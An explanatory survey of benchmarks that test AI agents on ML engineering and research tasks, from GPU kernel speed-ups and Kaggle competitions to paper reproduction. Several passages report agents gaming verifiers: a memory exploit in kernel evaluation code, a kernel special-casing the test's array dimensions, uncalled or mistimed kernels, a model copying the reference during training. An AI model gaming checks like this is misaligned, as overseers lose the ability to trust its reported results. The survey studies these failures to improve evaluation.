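# From ML engineering to open-ended research: how AI agents perform on each kind of benchmark task, and why they fall short on the harder kinds

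## What separates an engineering task from a research task

In machine learning, people fit a program, called a model, to data instead of writing its rules by hand. Nearly all the work happens on a computer, so a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) can attempt it. Over the past few years, researchers have measured how well language models do this work by building benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring methods. The tasks range from making a given piece of code run faster to writing a paper on a question that nobody has yet answered in print. Interest in the results comes largely from forecasting. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that many forecasts of explosive AI progress assume that AI systems will soon do AI research themselves, and faster code is only weak evidence for that.

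### A classifier, changed twice

Fashion-MNIST is a public collection of small pictures of clothing in ten categories. *MLGym* (Nathani, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) uses it for one of its 13 benchmark tasks. The agent receives a simple two-layer neural network and has to increase the share of test pictures it labels correctly. This network is the baseline, the existing solution that the agent must beat. Baselines vary a good deal in strength. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) supply several strong human methods with each task in *MLS-Bench*, including the best ones they could reproduce, so beating the baseline is a modest achievement in *MLGym* but close to a research result in *MLS-Bench*.

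An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. In MLGym, the model reads a description of the task and writes one command for the computer's command line. Software runs the command and returns the output, which the model reads before writing the next command, for at most 50 steps. The software around the model, called the scaffold (or "harness" in some papers), supplies the tools and determines how much of the history the model sees. MLGym's scaffold shows only the five latest exchanges, so by step 20 the model can no longer see a setting that worked well at step 10 unless it saved that setting somewhere. A score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold, and Nathani and colleagues compare model-scaffold pairs.

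The verifier is the program that scores a submission against a fixed measure. Here it runs the finished classifier on the test pictures and reports the accuracy. In MLGym the agent can read the scoring script but cannot change it. The agent can also call the script as often as it likes during a run to get its current test score. The test set is therefore not strictly held out, since the agent can keep whichever variant happened to do best on those pictures. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), the verifier runs only after the agent has stopped or used up its time.

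Suppose the agent changes the learning rate. Training adjusts the network's weights *w* in many small steps, *w* ← *w* − η∇*L*. The loss *L* measures how wrong the network's answers are, ∇*L* is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate η scales the step. If η is too large, the steps overshoot; if it is too small, the weights barely change before time runs out. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting chosen before training rather than learned from the data. An agent that tries 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and keeps the best may gain a lot of accuracy without changing the method.

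Now suppose the agent replaces the loss function. The usual loss for a classifier is −ln *p* for each picture, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the correct category. The agent uses −(1−*p*)² ln *p* instead. This reduces the loss from 0.105 to about 0.001 for a picture with *p* = 0.9, but only from 0.69 to 0.17 for one with *p* = 0.5. The loss on the harder picture rises from about 7 times the loss on the easier one to about 160 times, so training concentrates on the hard cases. Unlike the change to the learning rate, this is a change of method, and it raises the question of whether the new loss also helps on other data or with a larger network.

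Even so, an agent that inserts this formula has applied a known technique, focal loss, which researchers at Facebook published in 2017. The exponent 2 is also a new hyperparameter, which somebody will want to tune. Lyu and colleagues settle such cases by rule. They keep the settings that all methods share, such as the number of passes through the training data, within protected ranges, and let the agent change those that belong to the method under study. In a task about optimisers (the procedures that update the weights), the learning-rate schedule counts as part of the method, although in most other tasks changing it would be tuning. They also cap the size of the network, since an agent could otherwise raise its score by making the network bigger.

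They therefore define engineering as improving one fixed instance, by processing data, tuning, debugging or picking a better model, and science as finding a methodological idea that holds up outside the setting in which it arose. On this view, an outsider cannot tell the two apart from the edit alone, because the same new line of code could be either, depending on whether it has to work beyond the instance it was written for.

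### What the agent has to decide

Engineering and research tasks can also be distinguished by which decisions humans leave to the agent. The easiest way to leave more to the agent is to withhold starting code. Nathani and colleagues point out that the same task becomes easier with working baseline code and harder with no code or buggy code. Kenney (2024), in *ML Research Benchmark*, took seven tasks from machine-learning conference competitions and deliberately left out starter code to encourage research and problem-solving. For the clothing classifier, the agent would have to write the data loading, the network and the training loop before it had anything to improve.

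Besides writing code, the agent must choose a method and design experiments, deciding which variants to train, at what size and for how long. A bad choice wastes only minutes with a small classifier, but with a language model it can use up the budget, which is the agent's limit on time, computing power or money. In one experiment built around this problem, Lyu and colleagues gave the agent the computing power of two full training runs to split as it chose across up to 20 tests and four model sizes, from 51 million to 345 million parameters. The agent then has to judge whether a gain on the small model will carry over to the large one, which no verifier can check without heavy computation.

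Someone also has to decide how to measure success. If a task has a verifier, someone has already chosen the measure, such as accuracy on these pictures, and the agent can "hill-climb" by repeatedly changing something and keeping the change if the score rises. Kirgis and colleagues argue that hill-climbing does not help an agent choose its hypotheses, work out what evidence would settle a question, or recognise that an approach has failed and that it should start over. An agent asked whether the new loss function makes the classifier more tolerant of wrongly labelled pictures has no score to improve until someone decides how many labels to corrupt, how to corrupt them, and which other losses make a fair comparison.

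The last difference is who chooses the research question, and humans still largely do. In the "shadow evaluations" of Kirgis and colleagues, an agent works on the central question of a paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent decides almost everything except the question. MLR-Bench leaves slightly more to the agent by giving it one of 201 topics from academic workshops and having it find its own question within that topic.

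Most of the other kinds of task have a well-known benchmark. KernelBench contains 250 problems in speeding up kernels, the small routines that run on graphics processors. MLE-bench consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, and RE-Bench of seven research-engineering problems that human experts also attempted under time limits. For reproduction there are CORE-Bench, where the agent has the original code and data, and PaperBench, by Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, where it has only the paper and some clarifications. AIRS-Bench sets 20 tasks against the best published results. Each kind of task forms a rung on a rough ladder from engineering to research:

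| Kind of task | Example | Starting code | Method | Experiments | Measure of success | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making given code faster | KernelBench | given | agent, with the output unchanged | timing runs only | given | given |
| Kaggle competition | MLE-bench | agent | agent | agent | given | given |
| Long optimisation task, against human experts | RE-Bench | given | agent | agent | given | given |
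| Reproducing a paper with its code | CORE-Bench | given | given | given | given | given |
| Reproducing a paper without its code | *PaperBench* | agent | given in prose | given in prose | given, but hidden from the agent | given |
| Improving on the best published result | AIRS-Bench | agent | agent | agent | given | given |
| Inventing a method | MLS-Bench | given, with one part open to edits | agent, and it should be new | agent, with at most three tests | given | given |
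| Answering an open question | shadow evaluations | agent | agent | agent | agent; the original authors grade the paper | given |

The freedom a task gives an agent and the novelty it requires rise together only at the very end of the range. MLS-Bench lets an agent edit only one component and take at most 20 actions, so the agent has less freedom than in a Kaggle competition, but it has to come up with something new.

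### Two proposed ladders, and a dispute about the bottom rung

Nathani and colleagues propose a single scale for engineering and research tasks, with six levels that each stand for "a distinct degree of autonomy and scientific contribution". The third level concerns the state of the art (SOTA), the best result anyone has published.

- Level 0, Reproduction: agents can "reproduce existing research papers either with or without access to the original code".
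- Level 1, Baseline Improvement: agents can improve performance on a benchmark, starting from baseline code that is "not state-of-the-art".
- Level 2, SOTA Achievement: agents can equal the best result with "only a task description and access to the published literature" from before the winning approach, and without the paper or code behind it.
- Level 3, Novel Scientific Contribution: agents can make a new contribution, for instance a method that sets the best result on several benchmarks, that is "worthy of publication at a top ML conference".
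- Level 4, Groundbreaking Scientific Contribution: agents can "identify key research questions, directions, solutions" and produce work that merits an oral presentation or a best-paper award at such a conference.
- Level 5, Long-Term Research Agenda: agents can keep producing discoveries "over the span of weeks, months, or years", up to breakthroughs worthy of a Nobel or Turing prize.

The scheme defines Levels 0 to 2 by what the agent has at the start, and the higher levels by how highly other scientists would rate the result, which no verifier can check. The agent does not choose its own question until Level 4, which is above every row of the table. The benchmark that accompanies the scheme tests only Level 1, where agents improved mostly by finding better hyperparameters.

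Two papers can both report on open-ended research but test quite different abilities, because they define "open-ended" differently. Nathani and colleagues call their 13 tasks open-ended, meaning that the research community has not fully solved such problems and that several new solutions may exist. Each task still has a fixed score. Kirgis and colleagues use the term only for questions that have no such score.

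For the second ladder, from June 2026, Wang and colleagues plan three benchmarks named after stages of a research career, under the title *Act As a Real Researcher* (AARR). The intern benchmark covers entry-level research tasks that require diligence and sound method. The assistant benchmark will cover more independent contributions and critical evaluation, and the scientist benchmark will cover independent research with minimal supervision. Only the intern benchmark exists so far, with 82 tasks that researchers wrote by hand.

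Unusually, its designers looked for tasks that people find easy and agents get wrong. In one, the agent reviews a manuscript with fabricated experimental data, which it can detect because all the reported results end in the same decimal digits. The difficulty of these tasks has little to do with how much the agent must invent. Wang and colleagues also sort the intern tasks by scope, from adaptation through integration and innovation to open-ended problems, and they class 27% as innovation. So the intern tasks include work that, at least by its label, Nathani and colleagues would place at Level 3. The innovation label may be generous, since nearly all the evaluations finish in under ten minutes.

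The clearest disagreement is over where to rank reproducing a paper. Nathani and colleagues put it at the very bottom, below baseline improvement, whether or not the paper's code is available. This is sensible enough if tasks are ranked by novelty, since somebody has already found the method and the published results give the agent a target. But if tasks are ranked by how much the agent has to get right, the placement is hard to defend for papers without code.

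MLE-bench awards medals by comparing the agent's score with the human leaderboard of the original Kaggle competition. The agent submits one file of predictions and can use any method to produce it, so an agent that misunderstands much of the literature can still win a medal if its predictions are good. Nathani and colleagues describe these tasks as narrowly scoped and mostly within reach of current methods.

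In PaperBench, the agent has to write a whole repository from scratch, including a script that runs every experiment, and it may not look at the authors' code even if that code is public. It does not see the rubric, the list of outcomes it will be graded on, so it must infer from the paper what needs replicating. The rubrics for the 20 papers contain 8,316 items, an average of over 400 each. The agent gets no credit for a better method, because it has to build the one in the paper, including whatever the paper does not spell out. If the description of a classifier omits how the learning rate fell during training, the agent must find a schedule that reproduces the reported accuracy, and a mismatch could equally come from a bug elsewhere. Level 0 covers both this kind of task and reproduction with the code provided, where the agent mainly has to get existing software to run.

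*MLRC-Bench* (2025) also uses levels, numbered L1 to L8, but they rank the result of a run, not the kind of task. L1 means the run produced no valid output, and L5 means its result was close to the baseline. For L6, the agent must close between 5% and 50% of the gap between the baseline and the top human solution, and for L7, between 50% and 100%. These levels therefore can't be compared with those in MLGym's scheme, where a Level 5 agent might win a Nobel prize.

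These benchmarks use different scales. KernelBench compares results with the standard PyTorch library, MLE-bench counts medals, and PaperBench gives credit for items on a rubric. In MLS-Bench, the worst human baseline on each metric scores zero and the best scores half of the maximum, so half marks mean that an agent has matched the strongest human method. In PaperBench, half marks mean that the agent has missed half of the weighted rubric. MLGym scores agents relative to each other. For each task, it divides an agent's result by the best result any agent in the comparison achieved (or the reverse, where higher is better), then measures how often the agent comes within a given distance of that best. Adding another model to the comparison can therefore change the other models' scores even though nobody has rerun them.

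## Making given code run faster: GPU kernels and training loops

Speeding up existing code leaves an agent fewer decisions than almost any other machine learning task, because the agent starts with a working program and has to get the same result in less time. Researchers mostly test this on GPU kernels, which do a neural network's arithmetic, and on training loops, which call those kernels many thousands of times.

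### What a kernel does

A graphics processor (GPU) runs thousands of small calculations at once, and a kernel is the routine that its parallel threads execute. Most researchers never write kernels. They use PyTorch, a library in which a single line of code runs a kernel that specialists have already written.

A GPU has a lot of slow memory and only a little fast memory close to its arithmetic units, so moving numbers around can take longer than calculating with them. Take GELU, a function that many language models apply to their intermediate values:

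0.5·*x*·(1 + tanh(√(2/π)·(*x* + 0.044715·*x*³)))

If a programmer writes out this formula in PyTorch, the library launches seven kernels one after another, and each reads the whole array from slow memory and writes it back. Fusion combines these into one kernel that reads each number once, does all seven steps and writes the result once. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured a fused GELU kernel by GPT-5.5 that ran 8.5 times as fast as PyTorch's version and used about half the memory.

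Good kernels for central operations are valuable but can take years to appear. FlashAttention makes attention, the step in which a language model relates each word to the others, two to four times faster. It came out in 2022, five years after the Transformer, the architecture that relies on attention. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers then took two years to adapt FlashAttention to Nvidia's Hopper processors. Language models also have few examples to learn from, since CUDA, the language for programming Nvidia's GPUs, makes up 0.073% of one widely used collection of code.

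### How KernelBench scores a kernel

Each of KernelBench's 250 tasks has a short PyTorch program and a function that generates inputs of a fixed size. The model writes a replacement program and may replace any of the operations with its own kernels. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication. Level 2 has 100 short chains of operations, such as a convolution followed by two simpler steps, which should run faster when fused. Level 3 has 50 whole networks.

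The verifier first runs both programs on five random inputs and compares the outputs, allowing for small rounding differences. It then times both, averaging over 100 runs, and divides the reference program's time by the new program's time to get the speed-up. To check whether five inputs were enough, Ouyang and colleagues tested 100 generated kernels on 100 inputs and got the same verdicts as with five. But the extra inputs were of the same kind, which proved to be an important limitation.

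To combine correctness and speed in one number, they defined

fast_*p* = (1/*N*) · Σ 1(kernel *i* is correct and speed-up *i* > *p*),

where *N* is the number of tasks and 1(…) equals one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. Here are ten invented kernels, one for each of ten tasks:

| Kernel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | crashes | does not compile |
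| Speed-up | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 12 | – | – |

Seven of the ten kernels are correct, so fast_0 is 70%. Three of them (5, 6 and 7) are also faster than the reference, so fast_1 is 30%. Only kernel 7 is more than twice as fast, so fast_2 is 10%. Kernel 8 produces a wrong answer, so it doesn't count toward the score at any *p*, regardless of its speed.

With *p* = 1, a kernel that takes five times as long as the reference counts the same as one that is only slightly slower. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report the geometric mean of the correct kernels' speed-ups, in which a doubling and a halving cancel out. For the seven correct kernels above, it is 0.89, which means they are slower than the reference on average. The arithmetic mean would be 1.18, mostly because of kernel 7.

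### Scores in 2025 and 2026

At launch in February 2025, each model had one attempt at each task, with no tools or feedback, so none was an agent in the usual sense. The table gives fast_1 for some of those models and for three models from 2026.

| Model | Test | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | February 2025, one attempt | 4% | 5% | 0% |
| OpenAI o1 | February 2025, one attempt | 10% | 24% | 12% |
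| DeepSeek R1 | February 2025, one attempt | 12% | 36% | 2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | February 2025, ten turns with feedback | 43% | 72% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026, best of five, stricter test | 34% | 59% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May 2026, best of five, stricter test | 47% | 63% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026, best of five, stricter test | 52% | 65% | 32% |

The rows from the two years don't measure how much models improved, because the test conditions differed. R1's 72% at Level 2 is higher than any score from 2026, but Zhang and colleagues ran the newer models against a faster reference and on more varied inputs. Those models also worked without feedback, though each had five independent tries.

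PyTorch's *KernelAgent*, a scaffold in which several agents work on a kernel together, produced correct kernels for all 250 tasks. A later version, which also uses measurements from the GPU, averaged a 1.56x speed-up over a default PyTorch baseline on the Level 1 tasks. The PyTorch team reported these figures for its own system.

The typical error has changed too. In 2025, most kernels failed outright. More than 70% of those from ordinary models were incorrect, compared with less than 55% for o1 and R1, which write out long reasoning before they answer. These two did better mainly because their kernels had fewer compiler errors and crashes. All the models had about the same trouble producing the right numerical output. R1 was correct on 67% of Level 1 tasks and 62% of Level 2 tasks, but only 8% of Level 3 tasks, which involve whole networks, while o1 was correct on about 55% of tasks at all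 three levels.

By 2026 the main problem was that correct kernels were slow. GPT-5.5 solved 99% of Level 1 tasks correctly, and in 47% of them its kernel was correct but no faster than PyTorch. The corresponding share was 34% at Level 2 and 64% at Level 3. Other faults varied by level:

- At Level 1, many kernels worked only on the kind of numbers in the standard test. More varied inputs caught at least one model doing this on 26 of the 100 tasks.
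- At Level 2, where matrix multiplication often dominates the running time, models left much of the possible fusion undone or fused steps that hardly affected the total. Some used a numerically fragile formula for the variance, E[*X*²] − E[*X*]², which subtracts two nearly equal numbers. One such kernel by GPT-5.5 passed the standard test and gave wrong results when Zhang and colleagues tripled the inputs.
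- At Level 3, some textbook improvements backfired. Gemini 3 Flash rearranged a network's weights in advance to save a step that Nvidia's library already does at almost no cost. The result ran at about a quarter of the original speed and used 1.8 times the memory.

### When the speed-up was a fault in the test

In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented its AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to write kernels and improves them by evolutionary search, keeping good variants and modifying them further. The company claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as plain PyTorch. Outsiders could not confirm this. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, reports that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that they had bypassed the correctness check. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that by 24 February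 Sakana had admitted that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code".

*KernelBench v0.1*, an update from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, the group behind the benchmark, describes how such an exploit can work. The reference program leaves its answer in memory, and the evaluation code then reads the new kernel's answer from the same place. A kernel that does nothing passes because the correct numbers are already there, and it finishes almost instantly. Evolutionary search makes this worse because it keeps the highest-scoring variants, including any that exploit this fault.

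The same update lists other false speed-ups. Some programs contained a CUDA kernel but never called it, and others ran the work on one GPU queue while the timer measured another. Dozens of the tasks were also faulty because they finished in microseconds, and the fixed time needed to launch a kernel hid any difference in quality. The Stanford group enlarged these tasks until each took between 1 and 15 milliseconds on an H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. The ReLU task, which replaces negative numbers with zero, now takes about 530 times as long. The group also repaired chains of operations that cancelled themselves out and added an option to draw inputs from several distributions.

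It also recommends comparing every result with the hardware's physical limits. Multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices takes about 2 × 4096³, or 137 billion, operations. An H100 can do at most about 990 trillion per second at the precision in question, so the multiplication needs at least 0.14 milliseconds. Moving the three matrices through memory takes at least 0.03 milliseconds, but this can overlap with the arithmetic. A reported time below 0.14 milliseconds must therefore be wrong.

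This check catches impossible times for heavy arithmetic, but newer models produced subtler shortcuts. The standard ReLU task used only positive inputs, which ReLU leaves unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that simply returned the array if it had exactly the test's dimensions, which gave a 374-fold speed-up. The program called a proper kernel for arrays of any other size, so testing different sizes would not have exposed the shortcut. Zhang and colleagues kept the sizes and changed the values, running each kernel on the original inputs and on those inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. The negated inputs exposed the most failures.

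The other correction, a faster reference, had a larger effect on the average. Recent Nvidia GPUs have a mode called TF32, which slightly rounds the numbers in a matrix multiplication so that the chip can use its fast matrix units. One line of PyTorch code turns it on, but the standard KernelBench reference runs without it. With both corrections, GPT-5.5's geometric mean speed-up over all levels falls from 1.43 to 0.88, and no model reaches 1 at any level. Two language models then reviewed the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch, and a manual check of the ones both had flagged confirmed four as hacks. Shortcuts that the two models could recognise therefore make up only a small part of the remaining successes.

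The figure of 0.88 may be a little low. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their correction penalises programs that call Nvidia's library for matrix multiplication, which is often the sensible choice. They also repeated the test in BF16, a shorter number format for which PyTorch uses the fast matrix units by default. GPT-5.5's average at Level 2 was then 1.63, though fewer of its kernels were correct. Multiplications finish sooner in BF16, so the memory traffic that fusion removes takes up more of the total time. In one Level 2 task, the same fusion strategy gave a speed-up of 0.21 in the standard format and 1.70 in BF16. The paper's rough timings for this task explain why fusion helps more in BF16, but not why the program ran about five times slower in the standard format. The multiplication may have run without TF32. The results therefore support the narrower claim that models are poor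 at beating well-tuned matrix multiplication and quite good at fusing the steps around it.

Newer benchmarks set different standards for speed. *FastKernels* (2026) compares kernels with those companies use to serve language models, and SOL-ExecBench compares them with the maximum speed the hardware allows. A kernel that beats plain PyTorch could still fall short of both standards.

### Training a small model against the clock

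Agents have more freedom when speeding up a training loop than in a kernel task, because the outputs don't have to stay the same. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, participants race to train a small language model comparable to GPT-2 to a loss of 3.28 on held-out text, using eight H100 GPUs. They may change the optimiser, the architecture and the learning-rate schedule as well as the kernels. Between 2024 and mid-2025, human participants cut the time from 45 minutes to under three minutes, and each record came with its code.

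*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turns this history into 19 tasks for agents. In each task, the agent starts with the training script of one record and has to match the next record's gain. The score is the share of the human gain that the agent recovers. If the old record was 10 minutes, the next one was 8, and the agent gets to 9.5, it has recovered 0.5 of the 2 minutes, or 25%. Agents could also receive hints, which ranged from pseudocode to a short paper explaining the improvement. They struggled to reproduce the gains even with detailed hints.

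In 2026 the company Prime Intellect had agents search for their own improvements. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the agents ran a large automated search over training configurations, and Prime Intellect reported that they beat its human baseline. The company chose that baseline and reported the result itself. The result doesn't contradict the 2025 one, because the 2025 agents had to implement one particular improvement, whereas Prime Intellect's could try many changes and keep any that helped. A wide search also suits agents because they can keep running repetitive experiments, and much of it may be hyperparameter tuning.

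Anthropic tracks its Claude models on a task in which they speed up training code. Its post *When AI Builds Itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) reports a speed-up of about 3 times at first and about 52 times a year later. These are again a company's figures for its own models. A 52-fold speed-up is possible only if about 98% of the starting code's running time can be removed (1 − 1/52 ≈ 0.98), and a well-tuned matrix multiplication doesn't have that much room for improvement. It is therefore unsurprising that a model can speed up training code by a factor of 52 while GPT-5.5 averages a factor of less than 1 on kernels. The rise over the year is better evidence than the final figure, provided that Anthropic kept the starting code and the budget the same.

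### How far feedback carries an agent

Ouyang and colleagues tested how much feedback helps by giving R1 ten turns per task and varying the information provided between turns. With only its previous attempt to work from, R1's fast_1 rose from 12% to 18% at Level 1 and from 36% to 44% at Level 2. Adding compiler messages and test results raised it to 41% and 62%, and adding a breakdown of where the program spent its time raised it to 43% and 72%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the feedback rather than from extra attempts. Kernel tasks provide this feedback within moments, as an exact number, and the goal stays fixed, conditions that human researchers seldom have.

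The same property makes the verifier usable for training. *Kevin* (2025) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for kernels that passed the test and ran fast. Training used 180 of the 200 tasks in Levels 1 and 2, so only the other 20 at those levels can test the model on problems it hasn't trained on. During training, the model sometimes copied the reference program instead of writing a kernel, and its developers had to add strict rules against this.

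Feedback helps less when it doesn't show where the error is. A compiler error usually points to a line, but an output mismatch only shows that something is wrong. After ten turns, almost all of R1's remaining failures at Levels 1 and 2 were output mismatches, and on one 3D convolution it repeated the same mistake ten times. DeepSeek V3, a weaker model, gained almost nothing from feedback at Level 2.

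An agent can make steady progress and still end well short of the target. R1 cut the running time of a 2D convolution from 9.1 milliseconds to 1.13 by turn eight, but PyTorch needed only 0.47. R1 would probably have needed a different design, suited to the chip, to close that gap. Human experts spend most of their effort on such designs, and agents still find them hard. CUDA was also the lowest-scoring category in *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 36 longer tasks.

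## Kaggle competitions: MLE-bench

In a Kaggle competition, the agent gets only a folder of data, a description of the problem and a scoring formula, with no working program to improve. Many people have already attempted the same problem, so researchers can compare agents with human contestants.

### From contest to benchmark

Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) built *MLE-bench* from a pool of 5,673 finished Kaggle competitions. They excluded community competitions, which Kaggle vets less strictly. They then screened the remaining 586 by hand and kept 75. The tasks range from classifying photographs of dogs and cats to finding ink in scans of ancient scrolls.

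Kaggle often keeps the answers to its test data secret even after a contest ends, so Chan and colleagues built new test sets from the public training data. They usually set aside 10% of it, but some competitions needed a different split. A contest on New York taxi fares had 55 million training rows and only 9,914 test rows, so they set aside 9,914 training rows. The scroll contest had only three training samples, so they used one as the whole test set. Where the split is new, agents have less training data than the human contestants had and are tested on different cases. To see whether scores were still comparable, Chan and colleagues checked that the organisers' sample submission scored about the same on the old and new test sets.

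The grader then places the agent's score on the human leaderboard. Kaggle can keep two leaderboards, a public one that contestants watch during the contest and a private one that decides the result. Chan and colleagues use the private one, because people had sometimes fitted their submissions to the public one. Medals follow Kaggle's rules, which depend on how many teams took part:

| Teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
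|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100–249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 |
| 250–999 | top 100 | top 50 | top 10, plus 0.2% of teams |
| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10, plus 0.2% of teams |

The main metric is the any-medal rate, the share of runs that earn at least bronze. A score of 100% would require a medal in all 75 competitions, and only nine people had won medals in that many Kaggle competitions by October 2024.

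Chan and colleagues also grouped the competitions by how long they estimated an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding model training time. The low-complexity group has 22 competitions (under two hours), the medium group has 38 (two to ten hours) and the high group has 15 (more than ten hours). Many researchers run only the low group, called MLE-bench Lite, because a full run takes 1,800 GPU hours.

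### One competition, from description to medal

In a 2019 contest on molecules, the task was to predict the strength of the magnetic interaction between two atoms. Chemists use this number to work out a molecule's structure, but calculating it from quantum mechanics can take days or weeks per molecule. The agent gets the atoms' coordinates and a list of atom pairs with known answers, taken from an original 4.66 million. The description gives the score as

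(1/*T*) · Σ ln(MAE*ₜ*),

where *T* is the number of interaction types and MAE*ₜ* is the mean absolute error for type *t*. Lower is better. If there were two types with errors of 0.5 and 0.1, the score would be (−0.69 − 2.30)/2, or −1.50. Halving either error would lower it by 0.35, so the agent gains as much from a type it already predicts well as from one it predicts badly.

A sensible agent would compute distances between atoms, train a model for each type and hold back some data to estimate its score. No test molecule appears in the training data, so the agent should hold back whole molecules. It could easily hold back random atom pairs instead, but then its model will have trained on other pairs from the same molecules, and the estimate will be too good. The contest also supplies files of further chemical properties, but only for the training molecules, so a model that needs them as inputs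 won't have them at test time.

The agent finally writes its predictions to a file. It can use a tool to check that the format is valid, but the tool doesn't return a score. The rules forbid the agent to look up other people's solutions or to fill in answers from memory instead of training a model. After the run, the grader computes the score and finds where it would rank on the 2019 leaderboard. With 2,000 teams, for example, bronze would go to the top 200, silver to the top 100 and gold to the top 14.

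### Medal rates since 2024

In October 2024 the best agent was OpenAI's o1-preview in AIDE, a scaffold that the company Weco AI built for Kaggle competitions. FM Agent, which develops several populations of solutions in parallel, followed a year later. *MARS* (Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold from Google and a larger version called MARS+. *MLEvolve* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher score in half the usual time. An agent called Disarray has a still higher score on the leaderboard in OpenAI's *MLE-bench* repository.

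| Agent | Model | GPU and time limit | Low | Medium | High | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, October 2024 | o1-preview | one A10, 24 hours | 34.3% | 8.8% | 10.0% | 16.9% |
| FM Agent, October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | one A800, with evaluations spread over further machines, 24 hours | 62.1% | 36.8% | 33.3% | 43.6% |
| MARS+, February 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | two H100s, 24 hours | 78.8% | 60.5% | 44.4% | 62.7% |
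| MLEvolve, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | one H200, 12 hours | 80.3% | 64.0% | 46.7% | 65.3% |
| Disarray, February 2026 | four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | 24 hours | 90.9% | 72.8% | 71.1% | 77.8% |

Disarray's entry is marked "Known Leakage", and its code is not public. Leakage normally means that the agent got information about the test answers, so MLEvolve's 65.3% is the safer figure. Du and colleagues call their result the state of the art, but their comparison leaves out Disarray.

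### How AIDE searches

AIDE treats a competition as a search through complete scripts:

1. The model reads the task and a preview of the data, then drafts a script that trains a predictor, scores it on held-back training data and writes a submission file.
2. AIDE runs the script, for up to nine hours in this test, and records the score on the held-back data, called the validation score.
3. If the script crashes or produces no submission file, AIDE sends the error back to the model for debugging, up to 20 times in a row.
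4. Once a script works, AIDE takes the one with the best validation score so far and asks the model to improve it.
5. AIDE repeats this until it runs out of time or has produced 500 scripts, and submits the predictions of the best one.

This simple loop made a large difference in 2024. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of runs with AIDE, compared with 4.4% with OpenHands and 0.8% with MLAB, two general-purpose scaffolds. Those two often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, despite instructions to keep improving for the full 24 hours. Extra hardware barely helped GPT-4o, which scored 9.1% with no GPU and 10.2% with two. Chan and colleagues found no sign in the logs they read that it had tried to use the second GPU.

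### What tree search and memory add

AIDE's search is greedy, since it always builds on the current best script. If that script relies on a method with limited potential, the agent can spend the rest of the day polishing it. MARS and MLEvolve use forms of Monte Carlo tree search, which also returns to neglected branches. At each fork, the search takes the branch with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* · √(ln *N* / *n*),

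where *Q* is the branch's average reward, *n* is how often the search has visited it and *N* is the number of visits to the fork. Suppose that after 20 visits, branch A has an average reward of 0.8 from 16 visits and branch B has 0.5 from four. With *c* = √2, A scores 1.41 and B scores 1.72, so the search tries B. With *c* = 0.5 it stays with A, at 1.02 against 0.93. MLEvolve lowers *c* from √2 to 0.5 during a run, so it explores early and concentrates on its best branches later.

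MARS also gives faster scripts more reward. It rescales each validation score to between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by (*t*/*L*)^−0.07, where *t* is the script's running time and *L* is its time limit. A one-hour script gets about 10% more reward than a four-hour script with the same validation score. With this adjustment, 19.5% of new solutions improved on the best so far, compared with 16.1% without it.

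Memory lets the agent reuse lessons from earlier scripts. After a successful run, MARS compares the new code and score with the best previous solution and records which change made the difference. In a contest on detecting cancer in tissue images, a combination of networks scored 0.976, while one of those networks alone scored 0.982. MARS traced this to a weaker network that had trained too little, and recorded the lesson that it should not simply average models of unequal quality. In later attempts, MARS can draw on up to 30 recent lessons. About 66% of solutions used a lesson, and 63% of the lessons used came from a different branch.

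MLEvolve also lets branches borrow code ideas from each other. When a branch fails to improve three times in a row, the agent reviews that branch's recent history and, later in the run, the best solutions from other branches. If the whole search stalls, the agent combines parts of several branches into a new starting point. In a contest on bird calls, one branch stalled while using focal loss, so the agent switched it to asymmetric loss, a related formula from another branch. This kind of search is good at recombining known techniques.

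Du and colleagues tested the parts of MLEvolve on the 22 low-complexity competitions. Removing either the graph search or the memory lowered the medal rate from 82% to 68%. This is a drop from 18 medals to 15, so the estimate for each part is based on a difference of three competitions.

### Separating the scaffold from the model

The agents in the table of medal rates differ in model, scaffold and hardware. Chen and colleagues separated the effects of model and scaffold by running three scaffolds with two models on identical machines, with one A100 GPU each and a 24-hour limit. AIRA-dojo is another open-source scaffold that searches over scripts.

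| Scaffold | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Gain from the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 23.1% | 32.4% | 9.3 points |
| AIRA-dojo | 24.4% | 37.8% | 13.4 points |
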